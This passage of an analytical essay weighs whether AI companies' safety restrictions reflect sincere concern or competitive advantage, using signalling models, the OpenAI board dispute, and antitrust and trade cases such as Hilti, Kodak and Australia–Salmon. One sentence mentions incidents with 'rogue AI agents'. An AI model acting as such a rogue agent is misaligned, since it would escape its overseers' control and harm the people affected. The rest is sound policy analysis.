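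A public promise constrains a company only if the company would suffer for breaking it. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 assessment, scored the companies on how far they had kept them, and the scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Vague conditions also weaken a promise. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, but OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified.

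Signals with reducible costs have a different weakness, because they can persuade people without being informative. Quek found in experiments that reducible costs could make a signal more credible even when the costs were low, whereas the other mechanisms worked when the costs were high. But a lab with no interest in safety might pay for research on interpreting its models because it expects better products.

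### What the CSET paper said about OpenAI and Anthropic

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two acts by AI companies. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. Imbrie and colleagues thought the card was less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch set off a rush among competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews.

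Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. In a passage quoted by The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper said this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". It counted the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost, and said Anthropic's aim was to promote industry norms, not to recoup the loss through a larger market share. I think the paper settles on a motive too quickly. The signal is supposed to reveal the motive, and to infer it we would need some idea of what Anthropic lost and gained by the delay.

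Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI The Battle of the Board*, quotes the New York Times' account of this exchange and thinks even a rebuke was inconsistent with OpenAI's nonprofit mission. But Ilya Sutskever, a fellow board member, testified in October 2025 that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member to publish and had at one point supported Toner's removal, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

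The board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner later alleged that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors had already been discussing whether to fire him. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

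The quarrel was mostly about trust between Altman and the board, and it doesn't settle whether the paper judged the two companies correctly. It does suggest that a reputation for safety was worth something to an AI company in 2023. If so, the reputation Anthropic gained by delaying may have made up for part of what it lost.

### When a delay reveals a motive

Suppose delaying a model costs a lab $300 million in revenue but improves its reputation enough to bring in $200 million. A lab that cares only about profit would lose $100 million by delaying, so it releases the model. A lab that also cares about safety, and values the reduction in risk at $250 million, comes out $150 million ahead, so it delays. Anyone who knows the figures can tell from a lab's decision which kind of lab it is.

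Now suppose customers take the delay as proof that the model is extraordinarily powerful, and this marketing effect brings in $350 million. The profit-seeking lab gains $50 million by delaying, and the safety-minded lab gains $300 million. Both labs delay, so observers can't use the delay to tell them apart.

In general, a delay separates the two labs only when

benefit to the business < lost revenue < benefit to the business + value placed on safety

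With the other figures unchanged, the two labs act differently only if the business benefit is between $50 million and $300 million. Below $50 million, even the lab that cares about safety releases the model, so a lab that doesn't delay may still care. Within the range, a delay shows only that the lab values the lower risk above some minimum amount. That minimum is $100 million if the business benefit is $200 million, but only $10 million if the benefit is $290 million.

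Outsiders rarely know these figures. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the business benefit is $200 million and a 30% chance that it is $350 million. The safety-minded lab will delay in both cases, but the profit-seeking lab will delay only in the second. A delay therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, in favor of the safety motive. An observer who started at even odds should think it 77% likely, after seeing the delay, that the lab cares about safety.

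A reputation for being careful should benefit a lab less if customers notice that careless labs delay too. A reputation for having a dangerously powerful model could survive that discovery, because it doesn't depend on anyone thinking the lab is careful. The suspicion that warnings are advertisements is therefore a serious one, and the losses from actual delays need to be counted separately.

### Predictions that differ from the competitive view

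A lab that restricts its models for safety should relax a restriction when someone finds a better safeguard, even if doing so helps a competitor. It should apply its restrictions to its own staff where the danger is the same, and keep supporting a law after amendments that shift more of the cost onto large labs.

A lab that wants the whole industry to be safer should also want compliance to be cheap. In the two-firm example, the leader gained only because the rule raised its rival's costs much more than its own, so a profit-seeking leader would keep to itself any method that made the rule easier to meet. A safety-motivated lab would give the method away. Felstead lists several ways to do this, including sharing reports of safety incidents and pooling computing power so that smaller labs can run tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic took a small step in that direction by trying out evaluations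 of each other's models, although both are large labs, so neither was helping a newcomer.

Some safety research also improves a lab's products or attracts staff, so publishing it isn't always a sacrifice. It would be better evidence of a safety motive if a lab gave competitors something that lowered their cost of complying with a rule the lab had asked for.

### Sincere people and profitable beliefs

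People can sincerely hold a belief partly because it benefits them. An executive who thinks competitors are reckless, and whose shares would gain value if competitors slowed down, has little reason to examine that belief closely. Financial incentives can also affect which beliefs are common in an industry without changing anyone's mind. If some founders' fears happen to lead them to support profitable restrictions, and other founders' fears lead them to support ruinous ones, the first group will find it easier to raise money and stay in business.

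Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, concluded from their time on the board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to products. Neither statement implies that OpenAI's leaders were insincere when they made their safety commitments.

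Evidence that people inside the labs are worried doesn't answer this objection. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). With so many signatories, it is hard to believe that concern about AI is only a marketing line. But they wouldn't necessarily lose anything from a slowdown that bound every lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave up his equity in the company rather than accept an exit agreement that barred him from criticising it, although Altman later said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Kokotajlo's decision is better evidence of his own motives than a signature would be, but it isn't evidence of OpenAI's.

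Costly acts are still useful evidence here, because a belief held for its rewards tends to weaken when it becomes expensive. In the delay example, with a business benefit of $200 million, an executive who had talked himself into caution would probably find reasons to release the model after all. A restriction that depends on this kind of self-persuasion counts as competitively motivated under the test of whether the company would have adopted it with no prospect of gain, even if the executive defends it honestly.

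Anthropic's narrower promise to delay is hard to classify in this way. The company may have relaxed its views when they became a burden, or it may have reasoned correctly that a delay by one lab does little good when others are close behind. The two explanations lead to different expectations about precautions that work whatever competitors do, such as preventing a model under test from attacking other people's computers. The reasoning about delay gives a sincere lab no reason to relax those precautions when a rival catches up.

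## The view that motive matters less than effect and accountability

Some critics would judge a company's restriction on its AI by what it does and by whether anyone outside the company can overrule it. They think outsiders should stop trying to work out why the company imposed it, because motives are mixed and mostly hidden, and a harmful restriction does the same damage when the people behind it mean well.

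### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" grew out of his work in the US government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability to review rules that other agencies proposed. As Yandle (1983) recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. Industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of them.

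Yandle concluded that regulators were minimising their own costs rather than society's. A simple rule that applies to everyone leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce. For example, regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. Companies want protection from competition and new technology. The Sunday ban on alcohol sales therefore suits regulators, because it is easy to administer, as well as the Baptists and the bootleggers.

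The bootleggers care most about the details. Yandle points out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not. They benefit from a ban on sales because it removes their competitors, but a ban on drinking would take away their customers.

Established companies prefer rules that limit entry for the same reason. A rule that is stricter for new plants than for old ones works rather like a cartel, except that the companies don't have to agree among themselves and the Baptists help to enforce it. A pollution tax would charge the old plants too. A performance standard, which sets the result but not the method, would favour whichever company found the cheapest method.

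Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers (equipment that removes sulphur from smoke) on all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups celebrated. Western miners lost much of the advantage of selling cleaner coal. Even without knowing any supporter's motives, we can see that the law discouraged a cheaper way of reducing sulphur.

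The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's labels to AI in June 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The labels fit imperfectly because a lab that both warns about AI and sells it may fit both. The R Street Institute argues that these coalitions need not be cynical, but that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the favourable law directly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that capture often happens without corruption, through companies' greater expertise, their influence over the agenda, and staff who move between industry and government.

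In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support AI safety rules, but thinks the field has enormous potential for capture. The harms would include entrenched incumbents, less competition, and unfair barriers for smaller developers.

Capture can also produce a rule that is too weak. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, objects to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant says none of the past summer's incidents with rogue AI agents would have met that threshold. Limiting the power to block a model doesn't by itself make smaller harms legal, though Merchant suggests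 it would. But if he is right about the incidents, the bill would have changed little, whatever Anthropic hoped to achieve with it.

### Who decides

Transformer calls deciding who gets access to frontier models a new form of power, and says outsiders cannot know why Anthropic uses it as it does. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and understands why people want to centralise access, but objects that a handful of private companies would then decide who can work at the frontier. He would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

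Even people who trust Anthropic have a reason to want outside control. Just Security's discussion of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos raises the question of what would happen if the next lab with such a model preferred to release it quickly, or published its weights, which nobody could then withdraw. Anthropic's sincerity would not prevent that, so a policy also has to work for companies whose leaders are not yet known.

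Karpf believes Amodei means what he says, but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside the labs to the supervisors that governments station in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as their Anthropic colleagues would eventually apply for jobs there, and those paid the same would depend on the company's own funders. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

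Karpf's objection would apply to an honest company too, because it concerns the evaluators' incentives. It has less force if a public body pays the evaluators. But Karpf also makes two claims that depend on a judgment of motive. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals when they get in its way, and he infers from the company's plans to go public that Amodei's commercial ambitions come before his worries.

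Putting the government in charge raises similar problems. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models, the US Secretary of Commerce sent the company a one-page letter without first holding a hearing. *The Captured Exception*, an essay on the episode, says Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off worldwide, which it did by midnight. Critics called this "ad hoc" regulation, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner warns that pre-release testing could be rushed and suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

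Accountability therefore depends on procedure as well as who is in charge. An official who does not have to give reasons or hear objections can misuse the power to restrict AI much as a company can.

### Whether the market leaves room for motive

Some people in the AI safety community argue that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Training the best models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which investors and cloud companies will fund only if they expect the largest possible return. A lab that kept giving up revenue on principle would lose its funding to one that didn't. The usual example is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, after Microsoft had threatened to draw away much of the company's staff and computing power. If the argument is right, whether a company's leaders are sincere makes little difference to what the company does.

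The argument is probably right about sacrifices large enough to threaten a company's funding. It is weaker for smaller ones, since investors do not see every decision, and a lab that is doing well can make some decisions they dislike. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign entities. A commentary in the Irish Examiner, *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, says the episode shows a failure of governance "whatever one thinks of Anthropic's motives". But no law seems to have forced Anthropic to refuse, so the outcome depended on its motives, including any hope of pleasing other customers.

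### An effects test

A test of effects starts by estimating how much the restriction reduces expected harm compared with having no restriction. If another lab sells the same capability a month later, attackers will switch to that lab and the reduction will be small.

A safety rule can also increase risk. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, use game theory to study a company that builds a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a badly designed rule sets a minimum for the adapter's spending on safety, the builder may spend less because it can rely on the adapter. For example, if the rule raises the adapter's spending from 2 to 4 and the builder cuts its own from 6 to 3, the total falls from 8 to 7. Better-designed rules in their model improve safety and leave both companies better off.

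The next step is to estimate the harm from reduced competition, including higher prices, products that nobody makes, and research that outsiders can't do. Reduced competition may also change the risk itself. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) observes that safety and market concentration interact. With fewer rivals, labs may feel less pressure to cut corners, but a dominant lab may also let its product get worse.

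Finally, the test asks whether a less restrictive measure would do as well, a question that courts also put to companies. In this made-up example, a successful cyberattack would do $50 billion of damage:

| Measure | Yearly chance of attack | Expected harm avoided | Cost of lost competition | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4% | None | None | None |
| Block all cybersecurity use | 3% | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |
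| Allow vetted users only | 3.1% | $450 million | $100 million | $350 million |

The complete block does more good than harm, but it fails the test because vetting users does better. A company that chose the block may still have been sincere.

The last step also applies to the labs' request for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for the talks. Lawfare has suggested narrow legal protection for cooperation on safety, perhaps modelled on an existing exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity. If the labs only want to share test results, the narrow protection should be enough and a broad exemption would fail the test. An agreement to pause development is harder to fit into it, and antitrust law might prevent one, as Felstead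 (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

### Effects that nobody can measure in time

The result in the table depends on the size of the disaster. If the attack would do $500 billion of damage, the complete block has a net benefit of $4.7 billion, compared with $4.4 billion for vetting. The two are equal at $200 billion. People who disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be will therefore disagree about which restriction passes, even if they accept every other figure.

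Ten years without an attack would be almost no evidence that the complete block worked. The probability of such a decade is 74% if the block reduced the yearly risk to 3%, and 66% if it did nothing and the risk stayed at 4%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. AI models also change in less than ten years. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the general difficulty as the "pacing problem", in which technology develops too quickly for the law to adapt.

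Evaluators have to rely on forecasts of a restriction's effects, and much of the evidence for those forecasts comes from the company's own tests. A company has a reason to overstate the danger if it wants to keep a profitable restriction, and to understate it if it wants to release a model. In such cases, an observer who judges the effects without considering motive has to trust figures that the motive may have influenced.

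### When motive can be ignored

Motive matters less when a company can expect to pay for breaking a rule. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million, inspectors catch 20% of the companies that skip it, and the fine is $30 million. The expected fine is $6 million, so a company that cares only about profit skips the precaution. A company that also values the lower risk at $5 million takes it, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. If inspectors catch half the offenders, the expected fine rises to $15 million and both companies comply. In general, observers can ignore the motive when

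chance of being caught × penalty > cost of the precaution

This holds only if the company can afford the penalty and the rule covers the conduct that causes the danger. A law about releasing models may not cover how a company uses them internally, although Toner notes that unreleased models can leak or be misused by insiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff. That would leave fewer gaps, but lawmakers can't foresee every danger, and where gaps remain, a company's motives will affect how careful it is.

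Motive also helps to predict how long a voluntary restriction will last. If withholding a model is both safe and profitable this year, a careful company and a greedy one will both withhold it, so the effects this year won't distinguish them. They may act differently next year, when a competitor releases something similar or a large customer asks for access.

Even people who want governments to overrule AI labs sometimes compare how trustworthy the labs' leaders are. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the only leading lab head its authors have seen consistently keep his word. They call this a low-confidence and purely relative recommendation. The comparison matters because governments still leave many decisions to these leaders.

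Someone can use the cost of an audit and startups' accounts to work out whether compulsory audits would bankrupt them, without forming an opinion about Amodei. But anyone deciding whether Anthropic should keep control of Mythos without outside inspection has to form an opinion about him.

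## How courts and trade tribunals test a claimed safety reason

When a company shuts out a competitor, or a country shuts out an import, its lawyers often say the reason was safety. Judges have long had to assess such claims. They can demand documents and question witnesses, which most outsiders can't, but they can't observe motives directly, so they mostly check whether a concern for safety would explain what the company or country did.

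### Hilti's nails

The Liechtenstein company Hilti makes guns that use an exploding cartridge to drive nails into building materials. The cartridges come in plastic strips, which Hilti had patented. In the early 1980s two small British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti withheld cartridge strips from some customers unless they also bought its nails, cut discounts for those who bought only the strips, and refused to honour guarantees on guns that had fired other companies' nails. In 1987 the European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU (the predecessor of the euro). Hilti argued that the competing nails were unsafe and that it owed a duty of care to the people who used its guns.

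The Court of First Instance (now the EU's General Court) rejected this defence in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). It pointed out that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule that the nails were dangerous. Hilti's only explanation was that a complaint would have hurt Eurofix and Bauco more than its own measures did. The judges replied that if the authorities had agreed with Hilti and banned the nails, the two firms would have lost nothing they had a right to, and if the authorities had disagreed, Hilti could hardly have kept making the accusation.

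Complaining to a regulator is a gamble that suits a company with good evidence. Suppose a ban on the rival nails is worth $10 million to the company, and a finding that they are safe costs it $5 million because it loses its safety excuse. With an 80% chance of winning, a complaint is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = $7 million on average. With a 20% chance, it loses $2 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. The choice shows how much the company trusts its evidence but doesn't reveal its motive. A greedy company with proof that the nails shatter would also complain, so an observer learns more from silence than from a complaint.

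The Commission had other evidence that cast doubt on Hilti's stated safety reason. Hilti had told its salesmen not to put criticism of the rival nails in writing. It hadn't raised safety with Eurofix or Bauco, and it hadn't given users the warnings that its own legal expert thought a manufacturer owed them. It tried to prevent any use of the rival nails in its guns, although it partly conceded that many uses raised no safety concern. The court added that Hilti had produced no independent studies from the time of the dispute.

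Hilti also knew of a milder remedy that would protect users while leaving competitors in business. According to the European Commission's decision, the licences Eurofix and Bauco obtained to sell their own cartridge strips included a clause requiring reasonable precautions to make sure the strips were safe.

*Hilti* only partly supports the claim that judges can detect a pretext. The main holding is that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products that it regards, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous when the country has laws and officials to deal with them. On that reasoning, Hilti would have lost even if its safety concerns had been sincere. The judges commented on motive only when they reviewed the fine, and they found no evidence that Hilti had acted for safety.

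### Kodak's parts

Kodak sold photocopier parts to customers who did their own repairs, but not to customers who hired independent repair firms. The firms sued, and in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992) the U.S. Supreme Court examined Kodak's claim that it was protecting the quality of service, because customers would blame its machines for other people's bad repairs. The exception for self-service made this explanation doubtful, since customers who botch their own repairs are just as likely to blame the machine.

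Kodak also said that it needed to control its parts inventory costs. But a broken machine needs the same part no matter who repairs it. The repair firms also had evidence that Kodak had stopped equipment owners and parts brokers from selling to them, which would not have lowered Kodak's own inventory costs. The justices decided only that the case could go to trial, and said that Kodak's arguments might still prove correct.

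The jury found against Kodak. When the appeal reached the Ninth Circuit in 1997, Kodak was defending the policy as a way to protect its patents. The judges presumed this reason was legitimate but held that evidence of pretext could overturn the presumption. Kodak's parts manager had testified that patents "did not cross [his] mind" when the policy began. Only 65 of the thousands of parts were patented, and Kodak had not distinguished them from the rest.

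The same comparison works for a safety reason as for a patent. If a company restricts a thousand things and the danger it describes applies to 65 of them, the danger doesn't explain why it restricted the other 935.

The Ninth Circuit was willing to use testimony about people's state of mind where it suggests that the stated reason "played no part in the decision to act". Wanting to beat competitors does not prove pretext, since nearly every company wants to. The "played no part" standard is easier for a company to meet than a test of whether it would have adopted the restriction with no prospect of gain. A company whose safety staff argued for a limit can show that safety played some part, even if the sales staff made the final decision.

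### Repair shops and batteries

Manufacturers of phones, cars and appliances still cite safety as a reason to limit who can repair their products. At Congress's direction, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined manufacturers' justifications for these limits and, in *Nixing the Fix* (2021), found "scant evidence" for them overall.

The danger manufacturers describe is partly real. Lithium-ion cells of the same size and shape can have different chemistry, their labels may not show which, and a badly chosen or punctured cell can catch fire. Fight to Repair's *FTC Report Slams OEM Restrictions on Repair* quotes the FTC as saying that some of the safety concerns "give pause". But Grist's *Should customers be able to repair their devices* reports that the evidence of harm consisted of one incident in 2011, and that nobody had supplied data showing that authorised shops were more careful.

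Some manufacturers had also added to the danger by gluing batteries into phones, which made people without special tools more likely to puncture the batteries. iFixit, which sells repair parts and so has a stake in the issue, quotes the FTC's finding that manufacturers make repairs riskier by withholding parts and manuals. A manufacturer worried mainly about fires could label its batteries and sell people the right replacements.

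Although a lack of recorded injuries might mean that the restrictions worked, the absence of empirical research counts against the manufacturers, because the FTC had publicly asked for it and they had every reason to submit whatever they had. The finding is weaker than a court judgment, because the FTC relied mostly on what people chose to submit and neither side could cross-examine the other.

### Whether the act would pay without hurting rivals

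Another way to check a company's explanation is to work out whether its conduct would be worthwhile if competitors lost nothing by it. Werden (2006), an antitrust economist, recommends the "no economic sense" test, under which an act is exclusionary only if it makes no business sense apart from the way it removes competition. In words, the act fails the test if

profit from the act, leaving out any gain from weaker competition < profit from not acting

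Pate (2005) argues in *Exclusionary Conduct*, testimony to a federal commission, that courts should judge a company's conduct by the information it had when it acted. Pate had recently worked at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, which had argued for the test in court.

Suppose a company stops selling parts to outside repairers. It loses $10 million in sales of parts, but saves money on breakdowns that follow bad repairs, and may also take over the repairers' business. These made-up figures, in millions of dollars, compare the new policy with carrying on as before:

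| Situation | Lost sales | Saved on bad repairs | Gain from weaker competition | Profit without that gain | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bad repairs, many competitors | 10 | 4 | 20 | −6 | 14 |
| Many bad repairs, many competitors | 10 | 11 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Few bad repairs, few competitors | 10 | 4 | 2 | −6 | −4 |

When bad repairs are rare and there are many competitors to remove, the policy is profitable only because it removes them, so it fails the test. When bad repairs are common, it passes by $1 million, although the company gains far more from weaker competition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, published in 2008 and withdrawn the next year, objects that "only $1 of profit" from a legitimate source could excuse enormous harm. When there are few competitors, the company loses money even with the gain from weaker competition, so profit can't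 explain the policy. The policy may be a costly signal of concern for safety, or a mistake.

When an act has two benefits, separating them is also difficult in practice. Customers may switch to a company's own repair service because it is better or because there is no one else to hire. Werden concedes, in a passage quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, that the test may not be workable when an act brings both legitimate profit and profit from eliminating competition. Some critics add that a company can shut out rivals at almost no cost by misleading people. An exaggerated warning could do this and leave hardly any lost profit for an observer to find.

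Another weakness of the test as a guide to motive is that it counts only money. Suppose the company with few bad repairs and many competitors sincerely valued preventing the injuries at $7 million. It would have adopted the policy for safety alone, at a cost of $6 million, but it would still fail the test. Failure therefore shows that the company had a competitive reason for the policy, but not whether it also had a sufficient safety reason.

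### Disguised restrictions on trade

Trade tribunals face the same problem with governments. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, allows countries to restrict imports to protect health but forbids a "disguised restriction on international trade". Under Article 5.5, a country breaks the agreement if it demands arbitrarily or unjustifiably different levels of protection in comparable situations and the difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction.

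Governments rarely admit that a safety measure is a disguised trade barrier, so tribunals look for what they call warning signals. In *Australia–Salmon* (1998), Canada challenged an Australian ban on uncooked salmon, which Australia defended as a way to keep out fish diseases. Australia allowed imports of frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, though these posed at least as great a risk. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, counted the arbitrariness of this difference, its size, and the lack of a proper risk assessment as warning signals. Australia's report had identified the diseases but had not properly evaluated how likely they were to arrive and spread, and showing that they might was not enough.

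Two more facts supported the same conclusion. A 1995 draft of that report had recommended admitting salmon under certain conditions, but the final 1996 version recommended keeping the ban, and Australia didn't convincingly explain the change. Australia also had no comparable controls on moving salmon within the country. The Appellate Body relied on the signs together, not on any one of them.

The Appellate Body also rejected an additional factor listed by the panel that first heard the case. This was the difference in treatment between salmon and the other fish, which the Appellate Body thought repeated the first warning signal.

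### Cases in which the safety reason survived

France banned asbestos from the start of 1997. Canada, a major exporter, argued that people could use asbestos safely under proper controls. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001) the Appellate Body sided with France. The French government had decided to halt the spread of asbestos disease, and controlled use wasn't a real alternative because it would have left some people exposed. France did not have to quantify the risk, and it could rely in good faith on respected scientists who held a minority view. Canada objected that France still allowed substitute fibres that might be harmful, but the Appellate Body accepted that a country could ban a very dangerous product while permitting a less dangerous one.

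*Maine v. Taylor* (1986) concerned a bait dealer, Robert Taylor, who had 158,000 live fish shipped into Maine despite a state ban. The ban openly discriminated against other states, so Maine had to prove that it had a legitimate purpose and that no less discriminatory measure would serve that purpose as well. Experts testified that imported baitfish could carry parasites into Maine's waters and that foreign species travelling with them could upset the local ecology. Maine admitted some other live fish after inspection, which looked inconsistent, but biologists had accepted methods for inspecting those fish and none for baitfish, which are tiny and travel in huge numbers. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and said a state could guard against "imperfectly understood environmental risks" even if they later proved negligible.

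Neither ban was mild, and both helped someone commercially. They survived because the danger accounted for their details, including the exceptions.

### Five tests

The judgments support four tests of a stated safety reason, and the economics of exclusion supplies a fifth.

| Test | What to check | Counted against | Counted in favour of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether comparable dangers get the same treatment | Australia (bait herring); Kodak (self-service) | Maine (inspection worked for other fish) |
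| Prior risk assessment | Whether anyone evaluated the danger before the restriction | Hilti; Australia | France |
| Less restrictive alternative | Whether a milder measure would protect people as well | Hilti (warnings, safety clauses) | France; Maine |
| Recourse to authorities | Whether the company took its evidence to officials who could act on it | Hilti | Nobody: France and Maine were the authorities |
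| Profit without exclusion | Whether the restriction would pay if rivals lost nothing | None of these judgments turned on it | None of these judgments turned on it |

Companies can prepare for some of these tests more easily than others. A company that expects its safety reason to be challenged can commission a risk assessment, which costs little and may support the restriction as the company hopes. Consistency is harder to fake, because a company that treats all comparable dangers alike has to restrict products that make it money.

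Each test also covers gaps in the others. WTO law lets a country choose to tolerate no risk, and a country that does so can reject every milder measure as insufficient. Australia could have chosen zero risk for salmon, but it would still have had to explain why it accepted more risk from herring.

A claimed safety reason that repeatedly fails these tests does not explain the restriction. But the failures don't prove a competitive motive, since managers may have copied another company's policy or feared lawsuits. That uncertainty mattered less in *Hilti* and *Kodak* because there was separate evidence of a campaign against particular competitors.

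### Why judges avoid asking about intent

Judges sometimes ask directly what the decision-makers wanted, but a legislature or a large company contains many people with different reasons. In *Japan–Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), which concerned taxes that favoured a Japanese spirit, the Appellate Body declined to sort through legislators' reasons. It thought a tribunal could usually recognise protection by looking at "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure.

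Stray remarks can also mislead. A Maine agency had asked why the state should spend its money in Arkansas when it could spend it at home, and the appeals court in Taylor's case gave that remark weight. The Supreme Court thought it proved little beside the biological evidence. Companies can control what they write down, as Hilti's instruction to its salesmen shows, so a rule that relied on incriminating documents would mostly catch careless companies.

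A company also needs to know whether a plan is lawful before carrying it out. Pate argues that managers can apply the no-economic-sense test with information they already use in planning, whereas a court that weighs every effect on consumers may reach a result they couldn't have predicted. Pate accepts that the test permits some harmful conduct.

### Where the tests strain for AI

Fish diseases and asbestos had victims before anyone went to court, but the worst accidents that AI companies describe have never happened. It may be impossible to estimate their likelihood properly, so the lack of an estimate is weaker evidence of motive than it was in Australia's case. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a country act provisionally on what it has, provided that it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. An outsider can apply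 a similar test to an AI company by checking whether it states what it doesn't know, sets a date for review, and changes the restriction when the evidence changes.

A company's failure to report a danger to the authorities is weaker evidence of a pretext where the authorities are new. Britain had officials who could have banned the nails, so Hilti's silence was hard to excuse. Suppose that in those conditions a company with a genuine safety reason would stay silent 20% of the time, and one with a pretext 80% of the time. Silence is then four times as likely from the company with a pretext. If no official has the power or expertise to rule on the danger, the figures might be 80% and 95%, which makes silence only about 1.2 times as likely from the company with a pretext. A company could still show its evidence to independent experts. It could also ask the government to create a regulator, but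 critics already regard that request as competitive strategy.

Judging whether restrictions are consistent requires a way to compare dangers. The tribunal could compare salmon with herring because they can carry some of the same diseases. There is no agreed way to compare the danger of a model that finds software flaws with the danger of one that helps a rival lab improve its own AI. The comparison is easier when a single capability is open to some people and closed to others, as with Anthropic's limit on frontier AI development (see "Limits on using AI to build AI").

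*Hilti* doesn't apply directly to most AI companies, because the court's rule covers only dominant firms and several labs compete at the frontier. But its reasoning about who should decide what risks are acceptable is harder to dismiss. WTO law let France choose how much asbestos disease to tolerate because France is a government. An AI company that decides for everyone how much risk is acceptable is in Hilti's position, even when its evidence is as good as France's.

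## Who gained from earlier safety rules

People who distrust the AI labs often argue that established companies have used safety rules to keep competitors out before, so it would be no surprise if the labs were doing the same now. The strength of this argument depends on how often safety rules have had that effect, and on whether they also made the public safer.

### AT&T and outside telephone equipment

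Until the late 1960s, AT&T forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied to their telephones. AT&T wrote this rule itself and filed it with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as part of its terms of service, so the rule is closer to an AI lab's limits on the use of its models than a law is. Telephones send electrical signals into a shared network, and AT&T said it feared that outside equipment would damage the network or the service.

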